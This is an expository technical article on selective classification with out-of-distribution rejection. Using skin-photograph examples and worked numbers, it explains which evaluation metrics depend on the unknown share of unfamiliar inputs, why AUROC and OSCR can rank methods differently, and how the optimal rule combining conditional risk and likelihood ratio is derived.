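# Classifying familiar inputs and rejecting unfamiliar ones when the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown

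## What must the system decide, and what does it not know?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to give each new input one label from a fixed list. In use, it also receives inputs that fit none of these labels, and an ordinary classifier labels those as well. Selective classification with out-of-distribution data, or SCOD, is the task of labelling the inputs that the classifier can handle and refusing the others. It should refuse inputs that fit no label on the list, as well as inputs that do fit one but that the classifier would probably get wrong.

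Skin photographs will serve as a running example. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 cases that medical assistants had photographed with consumer cameras at 17 sites in California and Hawaii. An earlier system could tell apart 26 common skin conditions, which accounted for around 80% of the cases in its dataset. Hundreds of rarer conditions made up the other 20%, and some appeared in only one case, too few to learn from. A photograph of one of these rarer conditions still shows skin, but all 26 labels are wrong for it. The system may also receive pictures that show no skin, which Guha Roy and colleagues consider easier to catch because an unlisted disease differs from the listed ones only in subtle ways.

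Photographs of the 26 listed conditions, taken in the same way as the training photographs, are in-distribution (ID) inputs. Photographs of unlisted diseases and pictures without skin are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Researchers often call the unlisted diseases near-OOD and the pictures without skin far-OOD.

### The mixture and what to measure on it

Write $p_I$ for the distribution that produced the training data, $p_O$ for the distribution of OOD inputs, and $\pi$ for the OOD share, the fraction of deployment inputs that are OOD. What the system receives then follows

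$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_I(x) + \pi\,p_O(x).$$

This set-up comes from *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023). Only ID inputs have a true label $y$. The single term $p_O$ covers all OOD inputs, including both rare diseases and coffee mugs.

The system has two parts, a classifier $h$ that maps an input to a label and a selector $c$ that gives the probability of accepting the input. In practice, this probability is nearly always 0 or 1. Suppose 1,000 photographs arrive, 800 of them ID and 200 OOD, so the OOD share is $\pi = 0.2$.

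- The ID acceptance rate, $\phi = \int p_I(x)\,c(x)\,dx$, is the fraction of ID inputs that the selector accepts. If it accepts 720 of the 800, the rate is 0.9.
- The OOD acceptance rate, $\rho = \int p_O(x)\,c(x)\,dx$, is the fraction of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. If 50 of the 200 get through, the rate is 0.25.
- Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted ID inputs. If the classifier mislabels 72 of the 720, and each error counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk is 0.1. The 50 accepted OOD photographs do not enter into it.

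Two further quantities belong to a single input. The conditional risk $r(x)$ is the expected loss of the classifier's label at $x$ if $x$ is ID. Take a photograph for which the true class probabilities are 0.55 for eczema, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.10 for everything else. The best label is eczema, and $r(x) = 0.45$. Averaging $r(x)$ over the accepted ID inputs gives back the selective risk:

$$R^S = \frac{\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx}{\phi}.$$

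The likelihood ratio $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ measures how much more typical $x$ is of OOD data than of ID data. If a certain kind of photograph makes up one in a hundred OOD inputs and one in a thousand ID inputs, its ratio is $g = 10$. Franc and colleagues set $g(x) = \infty$ for an input that $p_I$ could never produce.

The papers use the same words and letters for different things, so it helps to check each paper's conventions before reading it. A 5% limit on the "false positive rate" means accepting at most 5% of OOD inputs in one paper and rejecting at most 5% of ID inputs in another. The table compares the terms and symbols used by Franc and colleagues with those in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) and *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*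 (Xia and Bouganis, 2022).

| | Franc and colleagues | Narasimhan and colleagues | Xia and Bouganis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false positive is | an OOD input accepted | an ID input rejected | an OOD input accepted |
| Symbol for the mixing share | $\pi$, the OOD share | $\pi^*_{in}$, the ID share | $\alpha$, the ID share ($\pi$ is the classifier's output) |
| Ratio used as the OOD score | $p_O/p_I$ | $p_I/p_O$ | none |
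| Meaning of $r$ | conditional risk | the rejector (1 means reject) | not used |
| Meaning of $g$ | likelihood ratio | not used | the accept-or-reject function |

The definition of "selective risk" also varies. Xia and Bouganis average the loss over all accepted inputs, including OOD ones, with an adjustable weight for the two kinds of mistake. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) weights the two equally, so each accepted OOD input counts as one error. On the 1,000 photographs above, this second definition gives (72 + 50)/770, or about 0.16, while the ID-only definition gives 0.10.

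### Two reasons to reject

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. The input may not determine the label, as when two conditions look alike in a photograph, or the model may be too simple, as when it draws a straight boundary between classes that a curve divides. More training data fixes neither problem. Novelty arises when the input is too unlike anything in the training set. The causes listed in the survey include gaps in the training data, broken sensors, inputs designed to mislead the model, and drift that brings in new kinds of data.

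A selector that handles only one of these will accept inputs it should refuse. Consider two photographs:

- Photograph A has $r = 0.45$ and $g = 0.1$. It looks like the training data, and the label is close to a coin flip.
- Photograph B has $r = 0.02$ and $g = 50$. The class probabilities point firmly at one label, but pictures like this are fifty times more typical of OOD data.

A threshold on $r$ alone rejects A and accepts B, while a threshold on $g$ alone does the reverse. The threshold on $r$ misses B because class probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". The usual confidence score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), has the same problem because it is the largest of the classifier's estimated class probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that rejecting can be the best decision even when the top class has a probability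 near one, provided $p_O(x)$ is far larger than $p_I(x)$. They also construct cases in which a threshold on MSP makes arbitrarily bad decisions. The best rule combines $r$ and $g$ in one score.

The system does not have to work out which of the two reasons applies. Xia and Bouganis note that confusing an OOD input with an ID input that the classifier would mislabel costs nothing, since the selector should refuse both. What does cost something is confusing the ID inputs that the classifier gets right with the ones it gets wrong. So a score can be a mediocre detector of OOD inputs and still serve well here, if the ID inputs that it mistakes for OOD are mostly ones the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. (A clinic might still want the reason, in order to decide who looks at the photograph next, but that is a separate requirement.)

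*Picking the Right Image to Classify* (Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary clinical photographs with unfamiliar lighting, angle or distance. The diseases are on the list, so a right label exists and the photographs are not OOD in the sense above, but they are not draws from $p_I$ either. The two-part mixture therefore has no term for them, and accuracy computed under $p_I$ does not cover them. Across six dermatology datasets and nine pretrained networks, two photographs from the same case received different predictions half the time on average. The paper also tested whether any signal from the network could identify the correctly classified photograph within a case. A measure of how typical the network's internal representation was did no better than chance. The classifier's own confidence ranked a correctly classified photograph above an incorrectly classified one with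 probability 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the dataset, where chance is 0.5.

### How the problem got its name

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the rule that is still the starting point for rejection. Under this rule, the system rejects an input if its largest class probability is below $1-t$, for some threshold $t$. Dalitz's *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (2009) explains that no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the best $t$ is 0.1, and the system should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%.

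Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known, which leaves ambiguity as the only reason to reject an input. That assumption fails in Dalitz's work on recognising characters in old prints, because a broken piece of a symbol belongs to no class. Dubuisson and Masson had already addressed such inputs in 1993. They named Chow's kind of rejection "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs too far from the training data. *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012) describes one version of the distance-reject test, which rejects an input when the overall density of the known classes at that point is too low. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps the division between the two kinds of rejection and still defines novelty rejection by regions with little or no training data.

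Computer vision researchers studied the second kind of rejection under two names, open-set recognition and OOD detection, while a mostly separate group worked on predicting a classifier's errors on familiar data. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that these were one problem and called it "unknown detection". In their example, a classifier of lions and tigers should be confident only on the lions and tigers it labels correctly, and unconfident on the ones it gets wrong, on leopards and on cars. In their tests, methods that were good at one part of the job often did poorly at another, and popular OOD detectors could make it harder to spot misclassified ID inputs. A year later, Xia and Bouganis renamed the task SCOD to stress that detection is a means to classification. In 2026, Li and colleagues criticized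 most work for still treating the two halves of the problem separately.

### What the training data leave open

Labelled training data provide information about $p_I$ and the labels, but not about the OOD share, how it changes over time, or what OOD inputs look like. These are three separate unknowns, and a method that handles one may not handle the others.

Xia and Bouganis observe that a practitioner can choose how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake, but can't control the mixing share and will probably know very little about it. The 20% in the skin example describes one dataset in which dermatologists had diagnosed every case. The share could be 5% at another clinic and far higher in a public app. It also affects the probability that a single photograph is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is OOD are $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)$, so a photograph with $g = 10$ is OOD with probability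 0.71 when $\pi = 0.2$, and with probability 0.09 when $\pi = 0.01$.

Paying an expert to label recent inputs gives an estimate of $\pi$, but only for the period the sample covers. If a dermatologist checks 500 randomly chosen recent photographs and finds 100 that do not belong, the estimate is 0.2, give or take about two percentage points. A news story that sends thousands of curious people to the app could raise the share to one half by the next month, and a threshold tuned to 0.2 would then be out of date. A system that learns from an unlabelled sample of past traffic has the same problem, because the share in that sample may differ from the share it meets later. Handling these changes requires either measuring $\pi$ repeatedly or using an objective that does not include it.

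Neither of those remedies reveals $p_O$. We can know that exactly 20% of inputs are OOD without knowing which ones, and we cannot compute $g(x)$ without $p_O$. Conversely, perfect knowledge of $p_O$ and $p_I$ gives $g(x)$ everywhere but leaves $\pi$ undetermined. Franc and colleagues' objective is to minimize selective risk subject to a minimum ID acceptance rate and a maximum OOD acceptance rate. The solution depends on $g$, and hence on what the OOD inputs look like, but not on $\pi$, so a change in the OOD share alone cannot make it wrong.

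The mix of OOD inputs can change while their share $\pi$ stays the same, and this can change the OOD acceptance rate of a fixed selector. Suppose a selector wrongly accepts 40% of images of unlisted diseases and 2% of images without skin. If all the OOD inputs show unlisted diseases, its OOD acceptance rate is 0.40. If half of them are images without skin, the rate is 0.21.

Designers can list only some of the possible unfamiliar inputs in advance. Systems that read photographs of the retina can receive pictures of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays, according to *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). For a classifier of apple-leaf diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) mentions flowers, other crops, and objects that are not plants. Dalitz objects to adding an "unknown" class and training on it, because the distribution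 of that class is itself unknown and ordinary training data cannot supply it.

Guha Roy and colleagues had some rare cases to train on, and gave them separate classes that lead the system to abstain. To test whether this also worked for diseases the network had not been trained on, they split the 199 rare conditions so that none appeared in both training and test data. They note that this may understate real performance, since some of the rare conditions in a clinic will be ones the system has already seen. The design addresses what OOD inputs look like, but not how common they are. The proportion of rare cases in the test set came from how the team split the data, and a clinic's proportion could be quite different.

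## Which quantities change with the OOD share?

A change in the OOD share alone does not change the acceptance rate for familiar inputs or the one for unfamiliar inputs, because each is a fraction within one group. Most of what an operator sees combines the two groups and so changes with the share, including how many inputs the system rejects and how far to trust the ones it accepts. Several published scores also depend on the share, which makes results from test sets with different mixes hard to compare.

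### One system at three shares

Suppose System A has a fixed threshold and accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs at three OOD shares.

| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs accepted | 9,405 of 9,900 | 8,550 of 9,000 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| OOD inputs accepted | 30 of 100 | 300 of 1,000 | 1,500 of 5,000 |
| ID fraction of accepted inputs | 99.7% | 96.6% | 76.0% |
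| Inputs rejected | 565 | 1,150 | 3,750 |
| OOD fraction of rejected inputs | 12.4% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The ID fraction of accepted inputs is the system's precision, $\kappa$. Franc and colleagues write it in terms of the OOD share $\pi$, the ID acceptance rate $\phi$ and the OOD acceptance rate $\rho$:

$$\kappa = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\phi}{(1-\pi)\,\phi + \pi\,\rho}.$$

The numerator is the fraction of all inputs that are ID and accepted, and the denominator is the fraction of all inputs that the system accepts. For System A, the ratio is $0.9405/0.9435 = 0.997$ at an OOD share of 1%, $0.855/0.885 = 0.966$ at 10% and $0.475/0.625 = 0.76$ at 50%.

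It is often easier to work with odds. Dividing $\kappa$ by $1-\kappa$ gives

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\phi}{\rho},$$

where the first factor depends only on the inputs and the second only on the system. For System A, $\phi/\rho$ is about 3.17. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, it accepts 3.17 ID inputs for every OOD one.

A system that accepted everything would have a precision of 99.0% on the same inputs, only 0.7 percentage points below the 99.7%. At a share of 1%, a dermatologist who goes through the 565 rejected photographs finds that only 70 are OOD and the other 495 are not. At 50%, nearly all the rejected photographs are OOD.

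The number of rejections is the only row of the table that an operator can measure without labelling any inputs. If both acceptance rates are known, the operator can also calculate the OOD share from it. With 1,150 rejections, the system accepts 88.5% of its inputs, so $\pi = (0.95-0.885)/(0.95-0.30) = 0.10$. This calculation works only while $\rho$ stays at 0.30. The number of rejections would rise if the OOD share grew, but also if a new kind of OOD input appeared that the system rejects more often, and the operator couldn't tell from the count alone which had happened.

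All of this assumes a fixed threshold. If a clinic can review only 500 photographs a day and keeps adjusting the threshold to reject exactly that many, the threshold changes with the OOD share, and so do the two acceptance rates.

### Two systems that swap places

System B is stricter. It accepts 80% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. Suppose that rejecting an ID input and accepting an OOD input cost the same, and leave aside any wrong labels on accepted ID inputs. The fraction of inputs on which each system makes a mistake is then

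- System A: $0.05(1-\pi) + 0.30\pi = 0.05 + 0.25\pi$
- System B: $0.20(1-\pi) + 0.05\pi = 0.20 - 0.15\pi$

The two error rates are equal at $\pi = 0.15/0.40 = 0.375$. System A makes fewer mistakes when the OOD share is below 37.5%, and System B makes fewer when it is above. If the share is 1%, A makes 525 mistakes on 10,000 inputs and B makes 1,985. If the share is 50%, A makes 1,750 and B makes 1,250.

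The OOD share above which B outperforms A also depends on how bad each type of error is. If accepting an OOD input is ten times as bad as rejecting an ID input, that share is about 5.7%.

Precision changes with the share but doesn't show this reversal. System B's $\phi/\rho$ is 16, which is higher than A's, so B has higher precision at every share. Someone choosing by precision would pick B even for the stream with 1% OOD, where it refuses 1,485 more ID inputs than A to keep out 25 more OOD ones.

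The ranking of A and B by F1 score reverses at an OOD share of about 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the ID acceptance rate. At a share of 1%, F1 is 0.97 for A and 0.89 for B, and at 50% it is 0.84 for A and 0.86 for B. Between 37.5% and about 44%, A has the higher F1 but makes more mistakes than B.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, and recomputes precision, the fraction of alarms that are right, for a stream in which 1% of images are synthetic. Precision is 0.57 for the single detector and 0.13 for the ensemble, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often. Nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alarms would be false, which overturns the practical conclusion a reader would draw from the paper's main results. If half the images were synthetic, the same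 error rates would give precisions of about 0.99 and 0.94, a much smaller difference.

### Measures that do not depend on the share

The most common measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the two acceptance rates against each other as the threshold varies. If $S_O$ is the detector's score for a random OOD input and $S_I$ its score for a random ID input, with higher scores meaning "more likely OOD", then

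$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S_O > S_I) + \tfrac12 \Pr(S_O = S_I).$$

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that we can estimate the AUROC as the fraction of all pairs of one OOD and one ID test input that the score orders correctly. Every pair has one input from each group, so the estimate doesn't depend on the OOD share. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that a detector with no information gets 0.5 at any share.

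We can't use AUROC to choose a threshold. Systems A and B could well be the same detector with a loose and a strict threshold. They would then have the same AUROC, but the choice between them would still depend on the OOD share.

FPR95 is the OOD acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. System A's FPR95 is 0.30. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, reports FPR95 alongside AUROC. Like AUROC, FPR95 doesn't depend on the OOD share, but it describes performance at a single threshold that someone could use.

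Selective risk, in the ID-only sense, excludes OOD inputs. If System A's classifier mislabels 10% of the ID inputs it accepts, its selective risk is 0.10 at every OOD share.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, combine selective risk and the OOD acceptance rate into one number, the SCOD risk:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R^S + \alpha\,\rho.$$

The user chooses $\alpha$, the weight on the rate of accepting OOD inputs, and it does not depend on the OOD share. With $\alpha = 0.5$, System A has a SCOD risk of $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$ at every OOD share.

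To compare whole selectors, the paper sets a minimum ID acceptance rate, finds the threshold that meets it with the lowest SCOD risk, and repeats this for every minimum between 0 and 1. AuSRT is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. Since $R^S$, $\phi$ and $\rho$ are each averages within one group, AuSRT doesn't depend on the share. Replacing the ID acceptance rate with total coverage, the fraction of all inputs accepted, would make AuSRT depend on the share. For example, System A's total coverage falls from 94% to 62.5% as the share rises from 1% to 50%.

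AUROC is independent of the OOD share only if the make-up of each of the two groups it compares stays the same. A selector should reject misclassified ID inputs as well as OOD ones, but if both are put in a single "should reject" group and compared with the correctly classified ID inputs, the AUROC can depend on the share, because the share determines how much of the group is OOD. Xia and Bouganis note that the result is a weighted average of two AUROCs, one for OOD inputs and one for misclassified ID inputs.

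Their 2022 results on ImageNet-200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, compare MSP with Energy, a score computed from the network's raw class outputs before they become probabilities. Averaged over their OOD datasets, Energy was slightly better at separating OOD inputs from correctly classified ones, with an AUROC of 92.1% against 91.0% for MSP. It was much worse at separating misclassified ID inputs from correct ones, at 82.1% against 90.4%. The network misclassified 19% of ID inputs. When the two AUROCs are weighted by the relative numbers of OOD and misclassified ID inputs, MSP's combined AUROC is about eight points higher than Energy's at an OOD share of 1%. At 50% MSP leads by less than half a point, and Energy moves ahead at about 60%.

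### Measures that do

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all thresholds. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, computes it as

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j,$$

where $P_j$ and $R_j$ are precision and recall after including all inputs down to the $j$-th highest score. Because precision depends on the share, the survey reports AUPR separately for each share it tests.

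AUPR comes in two versions, and the OOD share moves them in opposite directions. Precision is the ID fraction of accepted inputs when ID is the positive class, and the OOD fraction of rejected inputs when OOD is the positive class. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of roughly the fraction of positives in the test set, so at an OOD share of 1% it scores 0.99 on the ID version and 0.01 on the OOD version. *OpenMIBOOD* computes both and reports their harmonic mean. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests detectors on agents trained by trial and error, with a disturbance that begins partway through a run. The long stretch that follows would inflate AUPR, so the benchmark uses matched times, with a chance level near one half, and still uses AUROC as its main measure.

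F1 depends on the share because precision does, and its definition varies between papers. *OpenAUC* (2022) examined one version, the open-set F-score, which counts true positives, false positives and false negatives for the listed classes only. The paper proved that, under a mild condition, for any system there is another with the same F-score that accepts every OOD input. This is possible because the F-score doesn't distinguish false positives that come from OOD inputs from those that come from misclassified ID inputs, so their source can change while the total stays the same.

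Pooled selective risk counts accepted OOD inputs as well. With one error for each, as in the definition used by Li and colleagues, it is

$$R_{\text{pool}} = \kappa\,R^S + (1-\kappa).$$

The risk depends on the OOD share through $\kappa$. For System A, it rises from 0.10 at a share of 1% to 0.32 at 50%, while the classifier's error rate on accepted ID inputs stays at 10%.

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold loosens, and AURC is the area under it. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses such curves on ID and OOD data together, because AUROC and AUPR don't show whether the accepted inputs get the right labels. But these curves depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test set. At full coverage the system accepts everything, so the pooled risk is $(1-\pi)e + \pi$, where $e$ is the classifier's error rate on all ID inputs. With $e = 0.2$,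 the curve ends at about 0.21 if 1% of the test set is OOD and at 0.60 if half of it is, whichever selector is used. Xia and Bouganis plot a weighted version of pooled risk against the fraction of correctly classified ID inputs that the system accepts. They warn that the area under this curve is useful only for comparing selectors on the same classifier, because a classifier with a single correct prediction gets a perfect area if that prediction has the highest confidence.

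Li and colleagues proposed two measures in 2026 for systems with two scores, an OOD score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold. "DS" stands for double scoring. Write $n_c$ for the number of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly, $n_a$ for the number of inputs it accepts in total, and $n_I$ for the number of ID inputs in the test set. Their definitions then amount to

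$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\text{threshold pairs}} \frac{2\,n_c}{n_a + n_I}, \qquad \text{DS-AURC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R_{\text{pool}} : \phi = u\}\,du.$$

DS-F1 is the best F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC takes the lowest pooled risk at each ID acceptance rate $u$ and adds these up. Both count accepted OOD inputs, in $n_a$ or in $R_{\text{pool}}$, so both move with the share. For a single pair of thresholds, we can work out the quantity inside DS-F1 for System A:

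| System A, with 10% of accepted ID inputs mislabelled | 1% OOD | 10% OOD | 50% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk (ID only) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SCOD risk, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.760 |
| Pooled selective risk | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| F1 as in DS-F1, one threshold pair | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The OOD share in a benchmark often depends on how many images each dataset happens to have. Franc and colleagues list the sizes of the sets in OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, for their 2024 tests. OpenOOD combines 9,000 ID images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with either 5,640 images of textures or 70,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The OOD share is 39% with the textures and 89% with the digits. A system with A's two acceptance rates would have a precision of 0.83 with the textures and 0.29 with the digits.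 The same 5,640 textures make up only 11% of the test when the ID set is 45,000 ImageNet photographs.

This probably explains why Li and colleagues' near-OOD scores on CIFAR-100 were higher than their far-OOD scores, although near-OOD inputs are generally considered harder to detect. With MSP, DS-F1 was 67.4% on near-OOD data and 57.0% on far-OOD data, and AUPR was 84.0% and 66.7%. AUROC was almost the same, at 80.8% and 79.3%, so the detector separated both kinds of OOD data from ID data about equally well. The far-OOD group includes MNIST and two other large datasets, and the extra OOD images lower any measure that counts them. The kind of OOD input also matters, and the two effects can't be separated exactly from these figures, but I would not read the ten-point gap in DS-F1 as evidence that far-OOD inputs are harder to detect.

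### From a half-OOD test set to a stream with 1% OOD

Test sets that are half OOD are common. Franc and colleagues, for example, evaluated on that mix in 2024. Suppose System A had a precision of 0.76 on such a test and will now run on a stream with 1% OOD inputs. If the ID and OOD inputs are otherwise like those in the test, its AUROC, FPR95, selective risk and AuSRT stay the same.

Precision needs a correction. At an OOD share of one half the odds form reduces to $\phi/\rho$, and at 1% it is 99 times as large. A precision of 0.76 is odds of 3.17, which become 313.5 when multiplied by 99, or a precision of 0.997. For rejected inputs, we divide by 99 instead. On the test set 93% of them were OOD, which is odds of 14 to 1. Dividing gives odds of about 0.14, so only 12% of the rejections in the stream will be OOD. The half-OOD test therefore understates the precision of accepted inputs and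 greatly overstates the share of rejections that are correct.

To recompute AUPR for a different OOD share, we need the two acceptance rates at every threshold, from which we recompute each precision and then the area. For DS-F1, we have to repeat the whole search over threshold pairs, because the best pair may change. *OpenAUC* notes more generally that the best threshold depends on the OOD share, which is unknown at training time.

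Li and colleagues chose a pair of thresholds on a validation set with CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD inputs, then applied it to a test set with MNIST digits instead. The F1 was 26.0%, while the best pair for that test set would have reached 31.9%. Both the kind of OOD input and the test set changed, so the gap isn't due to the share alone.

It is still better to measure the rates on a balanced test set than on one with 1% OOD. With 10,000 test inputs, a half-OOD set has 5,000 OOD inputs and measures System A's OOD acceptance rate of 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.006. A set with 1% OOD has only 100 OOD inputs, and the standard error is 0.046. If the rates from the balanced set are reported, readers can compute precision for whichever shares seem plausible. They can't do this from a single AUPR or F1.

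### Why AUROC and OSCR can disagree

Two measures that are both free of the share can still rank methods in opposite orders. The best-known case involves AUROC and OSCR, the open-set classification rate. Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced the OSCR curve in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), partly because accuracy over a pooled test set can depend heavily on how many unknown samples it contains. For each threshold, the curve plots two rates:

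- the correct classification rate, which is the fraction of all ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly
- the OOD acceptance rate

For System A, this is the point (0.855, 0.30). When the system accepts every input, the correct classification rate equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The area under the curve therefore cannot exceed that accuracy, as *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes.

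*OpenAUC* proved that the area equals the probability that, for a random ID input and a random OOD input, the classifier labels the ID input correctly *and* the OOD input gets the higher OOD score. AUROC requires only the second half. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy. Let $U_c$ be the probability that an OOD input scores higher than a correctly classified ID input, and $U_m$ the same for a misclassified ID input. Ignoring ties,

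$$\text{AUROC} = a\,U_c + (1-a)\,U_m, \qquad \text{OSCR area} = a\,U_c.$$

A detector can raise its AUROC by giving misclassified ID inputs lower OOD scores, but this doesn't raise the OSCR area. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and two possible scores. The first has $U_c = 0.95$ and $U_m = 0.40$, which gives an AUROC of 0.84 and an OSCR area of 0.76. The second has $U_c = 0.92$ and $U_m = 0.80$, which gives a higher AUROC, 0.90, but a lower OSCR area, 0.74. For SCOD the first looks better, because the ID inputs it mixes up with OOD inputs are mostly misclassified. Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in Energy when they used iNaturalist photographs as OOD inputs. Energy detected OOD inputs better than MSP because it moved misclassified ID inputs closer to correct ones, but it separated OOD inputs from correct ones no better than MSP did.

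Franc and colleagues reported the conflict in 2023 with a different definition of OSCR. They divide by the number of *accepted* ID inputs, so their correct classification rate is $1 - R^S$, or 0.90 for System A instead of 0.855. They generated artificial data with known distributions, used the best possible classifier throughout, and varied only the selector's score. The scores used the likelihood ratio $g$, the conditional risk $r$, or a weighted sum of the two:

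| Selector's score | AUROC | OSCR | Selective risk with $\phi \ge 0.7$ and $\rho \le 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ alone | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.157 |
| $r + 0.2g$ | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.143 |
| $r$ alone | 0.76 | 0.86 | cannot meet both limits |
| $r + \mu g$, with $\mu$ chosen for each measure | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.133 |

AUROC and OSCR rank the first three rows in opposite orders because they measure different parts of the task. AUROC depends only on how well the score separates OOD from ID inputs, and $g$ is the best possible score for that. This version of OSCR depends on the classifier's accuracy on the ID inputs that the selector accepts, which favours $r$. It does not include the ID acceptance rate, so rejecting many ID inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly does not lower a selector's OSCR.

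The same thing happened on real images when Franc and colleagues compared six existing scores, using MNIST digits as ID inputs and the notMNIST dataset as OOD inputs. MSP had the lowest AUROC (0.936) and the highest OSCR (0.996). ViM, which combines the network's features with its raw class outputs, had the highest AUROC (0.983) and the lowest OSCR (0.990). The two metrics also ranked the other four scores in opposite orders, apart from ties. The differences in OSCR are tiny because the classifier makes very few mistakes on MNIST, but anyone choosing the best method by one metric would have picked the worst by the other.

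Researchers knew of this tension well before OSCR existed. Landgrebe, Tax and colleagues (2006), in *The interaction between classification and rejection performance for distance-based reject-option classifiers*, studied systems with one stage to tell the known classes apart and another to reject outliers. They warned that optimizing one stage may compromise the other.

*GHOST* (2025) cautions that the area under the OSCR curve shares many of AUROC's problems, because it combines all thresholds while a deployed system uses only one. The paper also reports the lowest OOD acceptance rate at which the system keeps 95% of its ordinary accuracy. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* likewise fixes a threshold on validation data, then reports a trade-off between the correct classification rate and the fraction of OOD inputs rejected.

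Franc and colleagues recommend evaluating methods by the objective they propose, selective risk under limits on both acceptance rates, as in the last column of the table above. The user has to choose the two limits, and some methods can't meet them, as happened with $r$ alone. Franc and colleagues suggest reading achievable limits off the ROC curve first.

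## What is the best rule if both distributions are known?

If we knew $p_I$, $p_O$ and the true class probabilities exactly, the best selector would accept an input whenever a weighted sum of its conditional risk $r(x)$ and its likelihood ratio $g(x)$ is low enough, and the classifier would give each accepted input its ordinary best label. Nobody knows these quantities in practice, so a practical method should try to estimate $r(x)$ and $g(x)$ and combine the estimates in a weighted sum.

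### Deriving the rule one input at a time

The system can accept an ID input and mislabel it, reject an ID input, or accept an OOD input. Put a weight on each mistake, $w_{err}$, $w_{rej}$ and $w_{out}$, and take the weights as given for now, since where they come from is a separate question. The total to minimize is

$$J(h,c) = w_{err}\int p_I(x)\,r(x)\,c(x)\,dx + w_{rej}\int p_I(x)\,(1-c(x))\,dx + w_{out}\int p_O(x)\,c(x)\,dx.$$

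Narasimhan and colleagues use this objective with weights that add up to one. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change which rule is best.

In the example of 1,000 photographs, the system accepted and mislabelled 72 of the 800 ID inputs, so the first integral is 0.09. (The selective risk was 0.10 because its denominator is the 720 accepted ID inputs instead of all 800.) The second integral is 80/800, or 0.10, and the third is 50/200, or 0.25.

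Now collect everything that multiplies $c(x)$:

$$J = w_{rej} + \int c(x)\,\Big[\,p_I(x)\,\big(w_{err}\,r(x) - w_{rej}\big) + w_{out}\,p_O(x)\Big]\,dx.$$

The constant $w_{rej}$ is what it costs to reject everything. For each $x$, the selector only decides whether to add the bracket to that constant. Adding it lowers the total when the bracket is negative and raises it when the bracket is positive. The bracket at one input doesn't depend on what the selector does anywhere else, so we can settle each input separately. Where $p_I(x) > 0$, dividing by $p_I(x)$ gives the rule:

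$$\text{accept } x \text{ if}\quad w_{err}\,r(x) + w_{out}\,g(x) < w_{rej}.$$

If the two sides are equal, accepting and rejecting cost the same and either is fine.

The label affects the total only through $r(x)$, so the best label is the one with the lowest conditional risk. If every error counts as a loss of 1, this is the most probable class, just as it would be without OOD inputs. The derivation also works for a fixed, imperfect classifier, as long as $r(x)$ is the risk of the label it gives. Franc and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their 2024 objective, the SCOD risk with a minimum ID acceptance rate.

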